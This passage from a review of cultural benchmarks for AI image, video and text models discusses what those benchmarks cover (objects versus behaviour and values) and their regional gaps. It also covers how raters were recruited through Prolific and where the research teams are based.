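Image benchmarks began with things that are easy to photograph, such as food, buildings and clothing. Even the "people" in *CuRe* are celebrities such as actors and politicians, so none of its six groups of items directly tests how ordinary people behave towards each other.

Newer studies, such as CulturalFrames, cover more of how people behave. The prompt-revision study covers work, policing, religion and family structures. In CultureVidBench, 386 of the 1,000 prompts concern social practices and performances, 342 concern rituals, and only 272 concern objects. One prompt describes a couple kneeling before their parents and serving tea at a Chinese wedding. The video models did worse on behaviour than on objects, so a benchmark of dishes and costumes would overstate what they can do.

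Image research largely leaves out values. A picture can't easily show, for example, whether a family thinks a daughter should choose her own husband. The value surveys described earlier cover such questions for language models, but no image study described here has an equivalent.

In text research, by contrast, norms and morals is the largest category in Al Ghussin and colleagues' list of benchmarks, with 36 entries, followed by knowledge with 32. Artefacts have 12 and social relationships only 7. (The list has 247 entries even with some benchmarks appearing twice, so it doesn't include all 277.) Text benchmarks lack coverage of places as much as of subjects. Of the 56 combinations of region and category without a benchmark, 18 fall under the four categories for values, 10 concern the context in which people communicate, and 10 concern their aims in communicating. These last two categories,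 which include much of what people would call good manners, therefore each lack a benchmark for more than half of the world's regions.

### Where raters and researchers work

The countries a study can cover depend partly on where researchers can find raters. Basu and colleagues recruited through the survey website Prolific and couldn't find local raters for Nigeria or Turkey. Rege and colleagues also used Prolific but offered their survey only in English, which rules out most Ethiopians or Vietnamese who don't read English and probably favours people with more education and more contact with foreign media. Of the raters, 92% had already used generative AI at least a few times.

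Han and colleagues also used Prolific but translated the questionnaire into each country's official language, and found three raters each for countries including Ethiopia and Nigeria. Translation is a fairly cheap improvement, but it still excludes people whose first language isn't the official one. These people often belong to the same minorities that the prompts leave out.

These four image and video studies come from researchers at institutions in Switzerland, Finland, the United States, India, Germany, Singapore, France and the United Kingdom. None of the four teams lists an institution in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Central Asia or the Pacific. However, where researchers work is weak evidence of what they know. The people who wrote prompts for Urman and colleagues came from 12 national backgrounds, seven of them in the Global South or what the paper calls the Global East. Two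 of the three researchers who examined SimpleQA grew up in Bangladesh and the third in Taiwan, though only one works in Asia.

Where researchers work may still affect which places they study most closely. Most of the prompt-revision team work in Zurich and one works in Helsinki. Their study tested Switzerland in three languages and Finland in two, and found these two countries the most flattened. The finding may well be right, but nobody has tested Kenya in Swahili, Kikuyu and English with the same method, so it is unknown whether Kenya would score higher.
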